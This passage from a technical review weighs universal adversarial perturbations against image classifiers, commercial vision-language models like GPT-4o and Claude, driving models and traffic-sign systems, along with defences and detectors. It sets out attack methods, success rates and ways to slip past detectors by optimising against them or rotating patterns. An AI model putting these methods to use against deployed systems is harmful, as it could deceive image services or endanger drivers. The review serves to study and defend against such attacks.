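The result for random noise also counts against the universal perturbation. Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by the full budget, trying up to 1,000 such patterns on each picture until one fooled the surrogate. The resulting pictures caused more errors on every service than the average attack. Selecting noise that fools the surrogate gives this method some help, but it uses no gradients. Across all the attacks, the misclassification rate correlated strongly with the overall length of the perturbation (above 0.8) and much less with the largest change to any single value (at most 0.41). Much of the damage at this budget therefore seems to come from the amount of noise, and an attacker limited to a much smaller budget would lose that advantage.

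The choice of surrogate had little effect. Differences between services explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates, the attack method explained another 24%, and the depth of the ResNet explained almost none. Surrogates pretrained on ImageNet were about 5 points more accurate than the others, but using them lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the rate of matched pictures by 2.0. Mao and colleagues conclude that "similarity" between a surrogate and a service is very hard to define. However, they judged it by accuracy and did not measure the kind of internal similarity that Cox and Bunzel recommend.

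VGG-19's advantage in the 2017 transfer table also disappeared. Among four VGG surrogates, VGG-16 did 7.8 points better than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 did no better than VGG-11. FGSM, a single-step attack, beat the universal perturbation by 20 points on these surrogates.

### CLIP and a list of labels as the surrogate

The surrogates in that study were small networks trained for the task. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) dropped the task-specific surrogate in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. Their attack, UnivIntruder, uses one public CLIP model, a public image dataset and a list of the target model's label names to produce a universal perturbation aimed at a label the attacker chooses.

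CLIP can stand in for many classifiers because it can compare a picture with any written label. A simple attack would push the embedding of the perturbed picture towards the embedding of the chosen label. UnivIntruder works with differences between embeddings instead. For a picture *x* with label *y*, a perturbation *v* and any other label *k*, let

*D* = *E*(*x* + *v*) − *E*(*x*) and *T*_k = *E*(*k*) − *E*(*y*),

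where *E* is CLIP's embedding of a picture or a text. *D* is the direction in which the perturbation moves the picture, and *T*_k is the direction from the picture's own label to label *k*. If *t* is the attacker's label, the attack looks for the *v* that will

maximise the average of log [ exp(cos(*D*, *T*_t)) / Σ_k exp(cos(*D*, *T*_k)) ],

where the sum covers the attacker's label and all the others on the list. The perturbation has to move pictures towards "hen", say, and also more towards "hen" than towards "partridge" or "school bus".

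Subtracting *E*(*x*) from *E*(*x* + *v*) mostly removes the effect of peculiarities in the attacker's own pictures. If they all have a slight blue tint, an attack on the raw embeddings would be partly optimised to correct the tint, which would be useless on other pictures. The tint affects both embeddings about equally, so subtraction mostly cancels it out. During the optimisation, UnivIntruder also randomly flips the perturbed pictures, rotates, shifts and rescales them slightly, and covers parts of them.

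Xu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured how often ImageNet ResNets then gave the chosen label. The full method succeeded on 77.6% of pictures. Success fell to 66.8% without the differences, to 20.4% without the other labels and to 2.4% without the random changes. The random changes, the most important part of the attack, are also the least new, since they come from older research on transfer. The choice of CLIP over other public models that link pictures and text mattered less. Averaged over seven families of ImageNet networks, success was 69.7% with CLIP, 65.0% with ImageBind and 51.5% with SigLIP.

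### Earlier attacks with the same surrogate

Xu and colleagues tested how much earlier attacks rely on a surrogate trained on the target's own data. They replaced the surrogate, an ImageNet ResNet-50, with CLIP and attacked the same ImageNet networks again. FFT optimises a perturbation for each image, while CGNC uses a generator to produce perturbations. CleanSheet makes universal perturbations using several surrogates trained on the target's data. The figures are targeted success rates averaged over the seven network families.

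| Attack | Surrogate | Budget 32/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | ImageNet ResNet-50 | 65.3% | 16.5% |
| FFT | CLIP | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| CGNC | ImageNet ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 28.5% |
| CGNC | CLIP | 28.2% | 3.8% |
| CleanSheet | Several networks | 52.9% | 10.7% |
| UnivIntruder | CLIP | 69.7% | 30.4% |

With a budget of 32/255, FFT's success rate fell from 65.3% to 11.2% and CGNC's from 66.9% to 28.2% when they no longer had a surrogate that shared the target's data. This is further evidence for the dataset-scope critique. UnivIntruder never had such a surrogate and still did best, though the comparison is somewhat uneven because it was the only one of the three built around CLIP.

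Halving the budget cut UnivIntruder's success rate by more than half. Its success rate was lowest on vision transformers, at 14.1% on ViT and 12.7% on Swin. At this budget, an attacker who has an ImageNet surrogate would succeed nearly as often with CGNC (28.5%) as with UnivIntruder, provided they can run CGNC's generator on each picture.

With perturbations of up to 32/255, UnivIntruder had average success rates of 96.5% on CIFAR-10, 94.5% on CIFAR-100 and 85.8% on Caltech-101 (101 kinds of object), all smaller collections. Xu and colleagues also attacked a classifier that recognises 83 celebrities. Written names worked poorly because CLIP does not recognise these faces well enough, but replacing each name with four photographs of the person gave a success rate above 90%. However, the team warped the perturbation to fit each face, so it was no longer a single fixed pattern.

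### Search engines and chatbots

Xu and colleagues added one perturbation, with target class "hen" and a budget of 16/255, to 100 random ImageNet validation pictures. They submitted each picture by hand to four image search services and three vision-language models, which they asked to "concisely classify what is in this image". They repeated the test with four earlier attacks, and the last column gives the best result from these four for each service.

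| Service | UnivIntruder | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Google image search | 53% | 12% |
| Baidu image search | 84% | 23% |
| Taobao image search | 68% | 16% |
| JD image search | 79% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 11% |

One of the pictures showed a squirrel monkey behind wire mesh. With the perturbation added, Google's search returned a Wyandotte chicken, Baidu returned a junglefowl, and GPT-4 described a hen in a cage. Taobao and JD had labelled the clean picture a safety net, so the attack did not replace a correct answer on either service.

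Xu and colleagues did not report how clean pictures would score under the same rules, but the earlier attacks serve as a rough control. They averaged between 7% and 13% across the seven services, so lenient scoring of unaffected pictures cannot explain much of UnivIntruder's 69% average. The attack clearly had a strong effect on these services, though how strong depends on what counts as a success.

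### What the 84% and the 80% include

For image search, a result counted as a success if it was a hen, another kind of bird, or an object that resembled a hen, such as a purse with a hen pattern. Counting only hens and direct synonyms, Xu and colleagues report more than 40% for each of the four services. For the vision-language models, an answer counted if it named a hen, even if it also named what the picture really showed. The full breakdown was:

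| The answer named | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The hen and the real object | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Both, with the hen as an unnatural overlay | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Only the real object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

The headline figures are the sum of the first two rows. Either outcome may satisfy an attacker who wants to plant a false object, but one who wants to hide an object needs the answer to omit it. That happened on 56% of pictures with Claude, 40% with GPT-4 and only 20% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o detected an artificial overlay on about a quarter of the pictures. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 because it processes pictures and text together, although neither model's design is public.

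The scoring also helps explain why UnivIntruder, at 16/255, averaged 69% on commercial services but only 30.4% on ImageNet networks, whose exact labels the attacker knew. The 30.4% counts a picture only if "hen" is the network's first answer. If "hen" may be anywhere among the first five, the figure is 68.0%. For the three vision-language models, the strict rate, which requires the answer to name only the hen, averages 34%. Under comparable scoring, the services look about as vulnerable as the laboratory networks, even though the attacker never queried the services.

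"Hen" was also a favourable choice. Xu and colleagues tried five target labels on ImageNet networks with a budget of 32/255:

| Target label | Average success |
|---|---|
| Hen | 69.7% |
| Sombrero | 69.1% |
| Jeans | 67.0% |
| Amphibious vehicle | 64.4% |
| Labrador retriever | 23.0% |

Some labels are harder to target than others, possibly because networks recognise those classes by features, such as particular colours, that a perturbation cannot easily imitate. An attacker who needs a particular label may need one of these. With 100 pictures, a success rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for the choice of pictures, not for how the rate would change with another label or perturbation.

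People may notice perturbations described as "invisible". Ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial attacks looked at 100 perturbed images with budgets from 8/255 to 32/255. At 16/255, they rated nearly all the images as normal but found the perturbation invisible in only 64.5%. At 32/255, the budget used for most of the laboratory results, the perturbation was largely visible, though the volunteers called only 32.7% of images abnormal. Ordinary users would notice less than experts who are looking for a perturbation.

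The attack can work fairly well even if the attacker doesn't know the target's full label set. When Xu and colleagues reworded the labels, such as using "heavy-duty lorry" instead of "truck", success fell by no more than 5 points, and adding 1,000 irrelevant labels made little difference. They did not know the commercial services' labels, so they used ImageNet's. But the test pictures also came from ImageNet, so these labels still covered everything in the pictures. A service that handles pictures unlike anything on the attacker's list would be a harder test.

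### One pattern for each target picture

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a more recent attack, which aims at a picture instead of a label, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* ("MLLM" is another name for a vision-language model). The attacker chooses a target picture, for example of a cat, and computes one perturbation, with a budget of 16/255, that should make the model describe any other picture as if it were the target. This method allows any target picture, whereas X-Transfer's targeted patterns cover ten fixed descriptions.

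The attack brings the embeddings of perturbed pictures close to the embedding of the target picture on several public encoders. Earlier per-picture attacks do this by comparing a random crop of one picture with a random crop of the other at each step. A universal perturbation adds a third source of randomness, because the pictures to be perturbed also vary, and the gradients become too erratic to make steady progress. Lu and colleagues made three main changes, and the share of new pictures on which GPT-4o was fooled rose with each:

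- Comparing with several crops of the target at once, including one centred on its most important region, raised success from 38.0% to 51.0%.
- Giving more weight to the parts of the perturbed picture that already resemble the target raised it to 52.0%.
- Starting from a perturbation that already adapts well to many different targets raised it to 61.7%.

They chose 100 target pictures. For each, they computed a perturbation from 20 photographs and tested it on 30 others. The table below also includes FOA-Attack, which computes a separate perturbation for each photograph, to show how much effectiveness is lost when one perturbation has to work on many.

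| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, new pictures | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |
| UnivIntruder, new pictures | 17.9% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| FOA-Attack, new pictures | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| FOA-Attack, the picture it was made for | 93.0% | 85.4% | 18.0% |

A perturbation made for one picture rarely works on another, but a universal one succeeds about two thirds as often on GPT-4o and Gemini as perturbations made for each picture. Its success depends on the number of source photographs used to make it. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 9.0% with two photographs, 27.0% with five and 42.3% with ten. The rate was still rising at 20, so an attacker with more photographs might exceed the rates in the table.

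The scoring is again generous. The attacked model describes both the perturbed picture and the target picture, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.3 counted as a success. On GPT-4o the average similarity was 0.27, so the successful answers averaged at most about 0.44. Lu and colleagues also chose three keywords for each target. GPT-4o's description contained at least one of them for 52.0% of pictures, at least two for 34.5% and all three for 9.9%. In many of the successes, the description included something from the target picture but not the whole scene.

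Every attack scores much lower against Claude, including the one made for each picture separately. Since the pictures, perturbations and scoring rules were the same for all three models, this is good evidence that commercial models differ widely in how easily they are fooled. The results table does not give Claude's version, but the paper's introduction refers to Claude 4.5.

### An independent re-run, and models that have changed

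The UnivIntruder row in that table comes from an independent re-run of the earlier attack. Lu and colleagues found a success rate of 17.9% on GPT-4o, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported 54%. The re-run used 100 different targets instead of one hen, and it compared whole descriptions instead of looking for one word. UnivIntruder aims at a written label, which puts it at a disadvantage when the goal is to reproduce a particular picture. Researchers who propose a new attack also have little reason to get the most out of an older one. The original figures may still be correct, but they do not carry over to other targets and other definitions of success.

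The fall on Claude was steeper, from 80% to 10.9%, but the Claude model had also changed. These two papers cannot show how much of the difference comes from a more robust model and how much from the scoring.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since replaced all the vision-language models in these tables with newer ones. Lu and colleagues' main results cover GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude, and an appendix adds GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) describes a different attack, which tries to make a model as uncertain as possible about its next word, and shows that some perturbed images still confused newer models. In one example, GPT-5 described suburban houses that were not there. In another, OpenAI's o3 described a subway car in an image that Gemini correctly identified as noise. These single examples don't show how often one fixed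 pattern would work on many pictures.

The cloud and search services have kept their names, but the companies can change the underlying models at any time. Amazon says its image service keeps learning from new data. The figures from Mao and colleagues therefore describe the services as they were in or before 2022, and repeating the study today would test different models.

Both groups that attacked image services reported their findings to the companies. Mao and colleagues received confirmation from AWS and Baidu. Xu and colleagues notified the operators of the search engines and language models but report no replies. Neither group mentions any change by a company in response.

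## Cameras, image processing and defences between attacker and classifier

In the tests on commercial services, the researchers edited an image file and submitted it. Many deployed systems take pictures with their own cameras and accept no files from outsiders, so an attacker's pattern has to pass through air, glass and software before it reaches the classifier. The fourth premise is that the pattern survives this and any defence the operator has added.

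### Control of the file and control of the scene

Anyone who uploads a picture to a search engine, chatbot, marketplace or moderation filter controls the image file. So does a website owner trying to get an advert past an ad blocker that recognises adverts by their appearance. *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) lists ad-blocker evasion among the realistic uses of universal patterns.

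An outsider attacking a driving system, security camera or face-recognition gate can usually change only what is in front of the camera, although one with physical access can also tamper with the lens. Someone who has broken into the data link behind the camera can alter the image data directly, but could also replace the whole image, and so would have little need for a faint adversarial pattern.

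A full-image pattern cannot be placed in a scene like a poster or sign, because it has to cover every pixel, including the sky and the distant background, and stay in the same position in the frame while the camera moves. A poster also blocks the light from whatever is behind it, whereas a universal perturbation slightly changes the existing pixel values. A budget of 10/255 limits each change to about 4% of the range from black to white, and uneven ink or a passing shadow can easily cause a larger one.

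The lens is the only surface that stays in the same place in every frame, but anything on it is too close to the sensor to be in focus, so a fine pattern would blur away. Physical attacks therefore use either a visible patch that covers part of the scene or a few coarse marks on the lens.

### What processing does to a fixed pattern

Even an attacker who controls the file may not control what the classifier receives. Suppose a service shrinks each upload by averaging every block of 4 by 4 pixels into one, and the attacker's pattern raises or lowers each pixel value at random by 10. The sixteen changes in a block partly cancel, leaving a typical change of 2.5. The attacker can avoid this by designing the pattern at the classifier's resolution and enlarging it to fit the file, so that shrinking roughly restores it. To do so, the attacker needs a good guess about the classifier's input size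 and whether the service crops the picture first, because cropping changes the pattern's scale and position.

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine waves, and rounds off the fine waves most heavily. It therefore tends to discard faint patterns made of fine detail.

Cameras alter a printed pattern in ways the attacker cannot determine in advance. Dim light lowers its contrast, an oblique view squeezes it, and distance shrinks it. In one simulated test in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, a patch 512 pixels wide hangs on a bus shelter. When the car is ten metres from the crossing and has to decide whether to brake, the patch spans 5–7% of the width of the 1,920-pixel-wide camera image, or roughly 96 to 134 pixels. It therefore keeps at most about a quarter of its resolution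 in each direction.

### Optimising for the changes

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how ordinary universal patterns cope with such changes and built patterns that cope better. They assume that a random transformation τ, such as a small rotation, alters the pattern before it is added to the picture. The attacker then looks for a *v* that will

maximise P[ *k*(*x* + τ(*v*)) ≠ *k*(*x*) ] over random pictures *x* and random transformations τ,

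while both *v* and τ(*v*) stay within a limit on overall length. One pattern now has to succeed on varied pictures and in varied forms at once, which is harder than either task alone.

Their algorithm takes a batch of pictures, draws 738 random transformations and adjusts the pattern along the average gradient. It repeats this until the pattern succeeds under enough of the transformations, and only then moves to the next batch. The number 738 comes from a bound on sampling error. To estimate a share to within ψ with probability at least 1 − φ, one needs

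*n* ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

samples, which gives 738 when both ψ and φ are 0.05. A simpler alternative also averages over random transformations but takes only one step per batch.

The table compares these two methods with the original universal algorithm on Inception-v3 and ImageNet. Each figure is the share of randomly transformed copies of the pattern that still fool the classifier on more than 60% of the test pictures.

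| Changes applied to the pattern | Original algorithm | One step per batch | Xu and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 2 pixels each way | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Rotation of up to 5°, with scaling, brightness and contrast | 22.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
| Rotation of up to 20° | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Rotation of up to 10°, with shift, shear, scaling, brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% |

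The zeros look worse than they are, because a rotated pattern that fools the classifier on 59% of pictures counts as a complete failure. Still, an ordinary pattern clearly weakens under changes that a person would barely notice. Most of the improvement comes from simply including transformations in the optimisation, and the more elaborate algorithm helps mainly with the harder combinations.

The pattern's success also depends on which image changes the attacker prepares for. A pattern optimised only for fog passed the same 60% test on 95.2% of foggy copies, but on only 3.9% of copies after JPEG compression and 0.1% after the combination in the table's last row. When Xu and Singh instead used random mixtures of generic changes to colour, shape and frequency content, the pattern passed on 78.8% of foggy copies and 73.3% of compressed ones, though it had not been optimised for either. An attacker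 who does not know how the image will change can therefore do fairly well by preparing for a broad mixture of changes.

All these changes apply to the pattern alone. This makes little difference for rotation or resizing by a web service, because rotating the sum of a picture and a pattern gives the same result as rotating each and then adding them, and a rotated photograph is just another photograph. But the rounding in JPEG compression depends on the picture and the pattern together, so the 73.3% is weak evidence about uploaded files.

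Xu and Singh's work also falls short of demonstrating a physical attack on an unseen camera system. They had no equipment to print detailed transparent stickers, and their only real-world test was on a radio system. When they applied a robust pattern made for Inception-v3 to other ImageNet networks, 65.2% of its transformed copies passed the 60% test on MobileNet, another convolutional network, and 35.1% passed it on a vision transformer.

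### Printed patches and lens stickers

A patch does not have to be faint, so its designer can use any colours, but only within a small area. The designer optimises it over many pictures, positions, angles and sizes so that it works wherever it appears. In 2017 Brown and colleagues printed a patch on paper and used it to make a classifier label the objects beside it as a toaster. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) object that such patches are obvious to people and that the attacker has to put one next to every object of interest.

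Co and colleagues tested patches on a larger scale, but only digitally. They optimised circular patches on 2,500 ImageNet pictures with full access to a ResNet-50, then pasted them into the 50,000 validation pictures. When a patch covered 16% of the picture, and so about 45% of its width, the network gave the attacker's label at least 80% of the time. This is strong evidence that one patch can work on many inputs, but the experiment didn't test printed patches or models the attacker had no access to.

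Li and colleagues moved the attack to the camera lens. They printed small dots on transparent film, placed it in front of a camera and photographed the result to learn how each dot changes the image. A dot appears as a translucent blur, and below a certain size, printing it smaller makes the blur more transparent but does not reduce the area it covers. The researchers therefore optimised only the positions and colours of six dots, choosing from ten colours they knew they could print.

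They then filmed real objects through the finished stickers and gave 1,000 frames from each of five videos to a ResNet-50:

| Object and intended label | Correct | Intended label | Another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard as computer mouse | 27.1% | 54.8% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard as space bar | 32.0% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
| Street sign as guitar pick | 19.4% | 60.5% | 20.1% |
| Street sign as envelope | 22.2% | 52.5% | 25.3% |
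| Coffee mug as candle | 33.0% | 42.7% | 24.3% |

The intended label appears in about 52% of frames on average, far too often for blur alone to explain the errors. But the frames of a video all show the same object. On ImageNet test pictures of many different keyboards, a digital version of the mouse sticker produced "mouse" only 36% of the time. The average over 50 random pairs of classes was 31%.

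The sticker is also less universal than the patterns of 2016, because Li and colleagues made each one for a single kind of object. The keyboard sticker, for example, was not designed to change how the classifier labels a mug. They had full access to the classifier and did not test the stickers on another one. The attacker also needs a few moments alone with the camera, and could use them to cover the lens instead, although a blurry dot looks more like dust.

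### Driving models in simulation

Vision-language driving models take camera images of the road and describe in words what the car should do. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* tests three of them, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scenario, a pedestrian is crossing the road, and a patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. The researchers optimised one patch against each model, using about 6,000 queries, then tested it on the other two.

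| Patch made for | On Dolphins | On OmniDrive | On LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

In a second scenario, a billboard patch meant to make the model steer right towards a motorway barrier transferred to other models with success rates between 61.7% and 74.3%. The paper's headline transfer rates of 73–91% are higher because they are ratios, in most cases a patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the model it was designed for.

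These are high figures for transfer between models with different image encoders, but the test was narrow. The researchers made a separate patch for each scenario, so each patch only had to work on successive views of one stretch of simulated road. Each success rate comes from five runs of 8 to 12 frames. The published tables do not give the rate of unsafe advice without a patch, so it is hard to say how much of the 58–72% the patches caused.

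Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, show patches on a screen at the back of a car driving ahead of the victim, to lead it along the attacker's route without a crash. A camera tracks the victim's response, and the system switches among five patches that push the steering left, right or straight by different amounts. When the attacker had access to the victim's model, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated routes for each of two driving models.

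Sun and colleagues then tested patches made for one version of a model called TCP against two other versions, on four simulated routes. The victim followed the attacker's entire route in six of the eight tests, and 89% and 79% of it in the other two. All three versions process images with the same type of network, a ResNet-34, so the test is closer to attacking a car after a software update than to attacking an unknown manufacturer's system. The attack also relies on choosing the right patch at each moment, so these results are weak evidence of what one fixed pattern can do.

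Weather also interfered with the attack, which failed in three of 14 simulated combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain blurred the patch in two of the three failures, and in the third a low sun reflected off the lead vehicle and shifted the patch's colours. The physical test used a toy car indoors, with a phone as the screen. The patches turned the car's steering by an average of 20.5° to the left and 13.1° to the right, compared with about 1° without a patch.

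*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the original idea of a universal perturbation. It adds one faint pattern to every frame of a recorded driving video and measures how far a driving model's steering output moves. On simulated videos, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the average error was 29.2° for one model and 25.6° for another. On real footage, with a larger budget of 5/255, a third model's steering moved by only 3.54°. The researchers suggest that the third model was less affected partly because it also uses the motion between frames, which the attack did not alter.

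This is a white-box attack, and each pattern is universal only across the frames of its own video. The test used recorded video, which doesn't respond to a wrong turn, so these angles show how the model would have steered but not where a car would have gone. An attacker would also need control of the data stream to add such a pattern while a car is driving.

### Traffic signs and production cars

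In these studies, traffic-sign recognition is the only driving function that researchers have attacked on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first success. The researchers altered speed-limit signs without access to the target's internals, printed them and drove past them. The signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system. This shows that a physical attack on a real product is possible, but not how common the weakness is.

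*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study for the NDSS 2025 security conference, tested the traffic sign recognition in four car models with attacks that other researchers had developed on academic models. In the original papers, these attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time on average when transferred. On the cars, two of the 30 combinations of attack and commercial system succeeded (6.67%), both against the same car's recognition of stop signs.

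The study attributes much of the gap to memory. Once a commercial system recognises a sign, it stores the sign for a while, even if later frames do not show it clearly. To hide a stop sign, an attacker therefore has to prevent recognition during the whole approach. Suppose a patch hides the sign in 90% of frames, each frame is independent, and one correct reading is enough to store the sign. The chance of hiding it for 20 frames is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real frames are far from independent and real systems may need several readings, but the calculation shows why a patch with a high success rate per frame can still fail on most approaches. Storing signs also helps an attacker who wants to plant a false one, since a brief success may be enough.

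These results are strong evidence against the fourth premise for systems that get their images from a camera. The attacks used visible patterns designed for particular signs, which is easier than fooling a classifier on arbitrary pictures, and most of them failed on products whose software the attackers had not seen. But only four car models were tested and one was vulnerable, so drivers cannot assume that their cars are protected. The simulated studies reported success rates of 58% and more, but they left out the memory and other software around the model, so they cannot replace tests on vehicles.

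### Training against the patterns

A defender can try to make the classifier itself more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-F on training pictures with universal patterns added. A new pattern computed against the fine-tuned network fooled it on 76.2% of pictures, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning. Repeating the procedure brought no further improvement, presumably because so many other universal patterns remain.

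Adversarial training goes further by making new attacks throughout training. The usual version, which uses per-image attacks, protects well but makes the classifier less accurate on clean pictures. Xu and Singh compared it with training on their robust universal patterns, using a VGG-16 and the small pictures of CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Transformed patterns that fool over 60% of pictures | Training time |
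|---|---|---|---|
| Against per-image attacks | 83.5% | 0.2% | 48 minutes |
| Against robust universal patterns | 90.1% | 0.4% | 12 minutes |

Defending only against universal patterns seems to give nearly the same protection with much less loss of accuracy. Xu and Singh call the result preliminary, and the 60% threshold would miss a pattern that fools the classifier on half the pictures. They also observe that few operators use adversarially trained models, because the models are less accurate and the attacks are hard to carry out. If so, most deployed classifiers lack this defence. Those that have it may still be vulnerable to visible patches, as the adversarially trained CLIP encoders in the X-Transfer tests were.

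Combining several models' answers gives limited protection. In the simulated crossing and motorway tests, combining the answers of the three driving models lowered the attacks' success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, to 58–64%.

A defender can also clean the image before classification. Sun and colleagues tried a filter that smooths areas of unusually sharp local contrast, which patches tend to have. It reduced successful hijacks from 13 of 14 routes to 9 of 14. Even that overstates the benefit, because in the four additional failures the victim followed 98–99% of the attacker's route before drifting off. A system that handles 20 frames a second has 50 milliseconds for each. The filter took 10.7 milliseconds per frame, while DiffPure, the stronger cleaning method from the transfer benchmark, takes about 200.

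### Detecting a pattern that attackers reuse

A universal pattern has to override whatever the picture shows, and this may give it away. Co and colleagues built a detector, HyperNeuron, on the idea that such a pattern must excite the network's internal features far more than ordinary pictures do. For a chosen layer, the detector summarises how strongly each feature responds to a picture *x* by a single number *A*(*x*). It compares this with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same feature over 50,000 clean pictures:

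*z*(*x*) = ( *A*(*x*) − μ ) / σ.

It then averages the highest of these *z* scores and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold. This takes 0.86 milliseconds per image, so it could check every image uploaded to a service or every frame from a car's camera.

Co and colleagues report detection accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a white-box pattern with a budget of 8/255 on ResNet-50, the AUC was 0.95. The network misclassified 83.5% of pictures with that pattern, compared with about 24% without it. For five targeted patterns at 10/255, the AUC ranged from 0.940 to 0.991. Patterns made on other networks, which an outsider would have to use, were also highly detectable.

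A detector with an AUC of 0.95 can still raise many false alarms. If the threshold is set so that 1% of clean pictures trigger it, a service with a million clean uploads a day has 10,000 pictures to check, and a car processing 20 frames a second gets a false alarm every five seconds on average. Detection of patches also worked best with a later layer and a different summary than detection of faint patterns, so a defender may have to run both settings.

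HyperNeuron needs no previous sight of the pattern. A defender who has seen many copies has a simpler option. Suppose pixel values vary from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of about 60, and the defender averages 1,000 suspicious uploads that all carry the same pattern. The photographs blur together, with a leftover variation of about 60/√1,000, or 2, while the pattern keeps its full strength of 10. Once the defender has recovered *v*, a single multiplication and sum tests any new picture:

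⟨*x* + *v*, *v*⟩ = ⟨*x*, *v*⟩ + |*v*|².

For a 224-by-224-pixel pattern that changes every value by 10, |*v*|² is about 15 million. If pixel values were independent, the other term would typically be around 230,000 after subtracting the average picture. Real pixels are correlated, which narrows the gap, but it starts very wide. The defender could also subtract the pattern and classify what is left. Reusing one pattern saves the attacker work, but it makes the attack easier to block than per-image noise. These defences do not work against per-image noise because no two pictures carry the same perturbation.

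The calculation assumes that the defender keeps the pictures, groups the suspicious ones correctly and faces an attacker who never changes the pattern. An attacker who knows about the defence can switch between many patterns, which the original algorithm can generate. Xu and Singh cite an example from radio communications, where Bahramali and colleagues found that subtracting the noise worked well against a single universal pattern, but that a generator of many patterns evaded this defence. A robust pattern might make evasion even easier. If it still works when rotated, each rotated copy is in effect a new pattern, and a filter that compares pictures with one stored version would probably miss it.

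A detector like HyperNeuron detects patterns by their effect on the network, so making a new pattern is not enough to evade it. The attacker has to include the detector in the optimisation and look for a pattern that fools the classifier without exciting its features so strongly. Co and colleagues report that, even then, the patterns that are harder to detect fool the classifier on fewer pictures. The attacker may accept that if one success in twenty attempts is enough. Such tuning also requires the attacker to imitate the protected model fairly well, and an outsider with only a surrogate would be adjusting the pattern to a detector they cannot see.

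## What the attack costs compared with per-image and query attacks

The first claim in the fifth premise is that the attack takes few resources. An attacker spends resources on making the pattern, on adding it to pictures and on failed attempts. Adding a universal pattern takes almost no computation, because it requires one addition per pixel value and no further optimisation. This saving is the focus of most arguments for universal attacks, but failed attempts and the work of making the pattern can take far more resources.

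### Making the pattern

Pictures are the easiest thing for an attacker to get. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 for each pattern, about ten per ImageNet class. On GoogLeNet, a pattern made from 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, still fooled over 30% of the validation images, compared with 78.9% for the full set. Xu and Singh made their robust patterns from 2,000 pictures, and Lu and colleagues used 20 photographs for each target. Anyone can download that many, so collecting pictures adds little work unless the target system handles rare kinds of images.

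Computation is also modest. Xu and Singh ran all their experiments on a desktop PC with one consumer graphics card. Huang and colleagues measured the cost of X-Transfer in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. With a pool of 16 surrogates, the time depended on how many of them the attack used at each step:

| Surrogates used per step | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 |
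| 4 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 8.0 |

In theory, computing time should rise in proportion to the number of surrogates used per step. The measured times follow that rule only loosely. Going from four surrogates to eight added almost no time, but going from eight to 12 tripled it. Huang and colleagues mention slow individual surrogates, loading times and communication between processors as possible reasons. The extra computation also helped very little, since using one surrogate per step worked about as well as using all 16.

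At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the cheapest of these runs costs about $14 and the most expensive about $384. The 64-surrogate version, which had the best success rates, uses 16 surrogates per step from a pool that includes larger encoders, so it probably costs more. Some attackers could avoid this expense by using the finished patterns that Huang and colleagues have published for testing defences. But a defender can download the same patterns and check uploads for them.

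The effort needed to find a suitable surrogate is harder to estimate. Xu and colleagues argue that collecting surrogates for different tasks takes significant time and resources, and they cite a drop of 40% in some cases where the surrogate was unsuitable. Their own attack, UnivIntruder, avoids the search by using one public CLIP model, but it assumes that the attacker knows the target's complete list of labels, its general task and its input image size. All of this is public for an ImageNet classifier, but an attacker may have to guess it for a company's moderation filter. UnivIntruder did, however, tolerate reworded and padded label lists well.

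### When a universal pattern pays for itself

Suppose a universal pattern costs *U* to make and succeeds with probability *p* on each picture. A per-image attack costs *c* for every picture and succeeds with probability *q*. If the attacker has *N* pictures, tries each once and pays nothing for failures, the expected cost per success is

*U* / (*Np*) for the universal pattern and *c* / *q* for the per-image attack.

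The universal pattern is therefore cheaper per success when

*N* > *Uq* / (*pc*).

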